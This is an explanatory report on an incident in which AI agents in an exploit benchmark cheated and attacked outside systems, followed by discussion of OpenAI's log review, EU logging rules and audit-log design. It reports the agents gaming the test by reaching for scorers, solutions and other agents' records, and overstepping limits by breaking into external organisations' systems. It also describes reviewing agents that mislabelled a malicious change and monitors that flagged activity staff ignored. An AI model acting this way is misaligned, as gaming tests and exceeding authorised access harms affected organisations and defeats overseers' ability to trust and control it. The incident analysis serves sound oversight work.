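METR's evidence is the agents' stated reasoning. An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most agents received both labels. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

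Patterns in the agents' behaviour are evidence of why they cheated that doesn't depend on what they wrote. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. This fits the explanation that agents turned to cheating when they couldn't succeed honestly. But agents also joined the board more often when they had more room to reason, and an agent stuck on a hard task keeps going for longer. Records alone can't fully separate the two effects.

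The Decoder lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, including whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. No log of the incident can establish the first, because it concerns events that never happened. Reruns might, but METR could not use the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR expects a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

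OpenAI reports that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run from the incident. This doesn't show what the agents would have done once blocked. OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, and found that the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they estimate how agents behave under new conditions rather than what caused the attack in July.

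OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Developers who have studied an incident can easily build a monitor that catches it, so the next incident will be a better test. Even with an alert, staff might not have stopped the test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

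Neither report can rule out further violations. METR's staff couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no case of deliberate deception by these agents but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

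### OpenAI's review of past activity

Searching old records for unknown violations costs much more than investigating a known one. By early August, OpenAI's investigators had scanned over 7 billion logs using 3 million hours of graphics processor time, according to Fortune (2026). Outside experts estimated the cost at $4 million to $15 million. Fortune's best guess was $7 million, or about a tenth of a cent per log.

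OpenAI has since extended the search to activity on outside systems that nobody had explicitly requested. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the volume of data at roughly 50 petabytes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, gives the cost as more than US$500,000 a day. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* says the review is expected to take months. At that daily rate, three months would cost at least US$45 million.

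Not all of the more than 100 notifications concern break-ins. Mint reports that in some cases the models used internet access in unintended ways or had fewer restrictions than they should have had. The total isn't final because the review continues. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that in June its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. It informed the state government after a 48-hour review. The website was the sixth Australian government site to receive such a notice since September.

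Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian attributed the late discovery to the volume of data. OpenAI presumably had the relevant records for more than three months before anyone noticed the access. Until the search is finished, an organisation that has heard nothing from OpenAI can't conclude that the agents didn't access its systems.

### Logging duties and scattered records

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

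These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides on loans to individuals would.

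Article 12 does not require a hash chain or outside copies. It also specifies little about what the log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. A log could meet the article's wording and still be weak evidence in a dispute.

Six months may also be too short. According to OpenAI, agents first improperly wrote a file to its software service on 20 April 2026. A company that deleted logs after six months would lose the log entry for that file around 20 October, while a review like OpenAI's was still in progress.

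Even a company that deletes no records may have trouble putting them together. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST published in March, lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the obstacles to monitoring AI after release. It also reports that organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It collects participants' views and does not measure how often scattered logs have delayed an investigation.

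The payments agent's records are split across four systems. The gateway has the tool arguments, the bank has the transfer, the model's provider knows which version answered, and a separate system has the approval. Investigators can join these records only if every system stores the same run number and the clocks agree. The agent makes more than two calls a second, so if two clocks differ by three seconds, investigators can't be sure of the order of about seven calls.

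### The cost and privacy of fuller records

The context takes up most of the space in a full record because each step repeats the earlier ones. If every tool call adds 4 kilobytes of text, the context reaches 80 kilobytes by the twentieth call. Storing the whole context at every call would take 840 kilobytes per run, or 8.4 gigabytes a day for the payments agent. Storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces the model received would reduce this to 0.8 gigabytes a day. Storing either amount costs little compared with reading it, as OpenAI's review demonstrates.

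Fuller records also contain more personal information. Invoices include names, addresses and bank details, and an email thread may mention an employee's illness. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the text, keeping secrets such as passwords out of the log, and giving investigators access only to the runs they need.

EU data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they keep and sometimes to erase it, which conflicts with using a hash chain that reveals any change. The usual solution is to keep the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, so the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. However, a plain hash of a bank account number isn't private, because an attacker could hash every possible number until one matches. The software therefore adds a long random value to the text before hashing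 it, and deletes that value along with the text. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, a company can instead delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it removed nothing else.

After a deletion, the chain still shows that an entry existed, but nobody can recover what it contained. If the deleted text was the invoice that misled the agent, the company can no longer examine the instruction planted in it or rerun the agent with that instruction removed.

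The operator could keep the full context only for the 500 daily runs that involve a new account or recently changed bank details. This would cut storage by about 95 per cent. But if one of the day's two violations falls among the other 9,500 runs, as in the earlier example, investigators would have only that run's tool calls, not the text that led to them.
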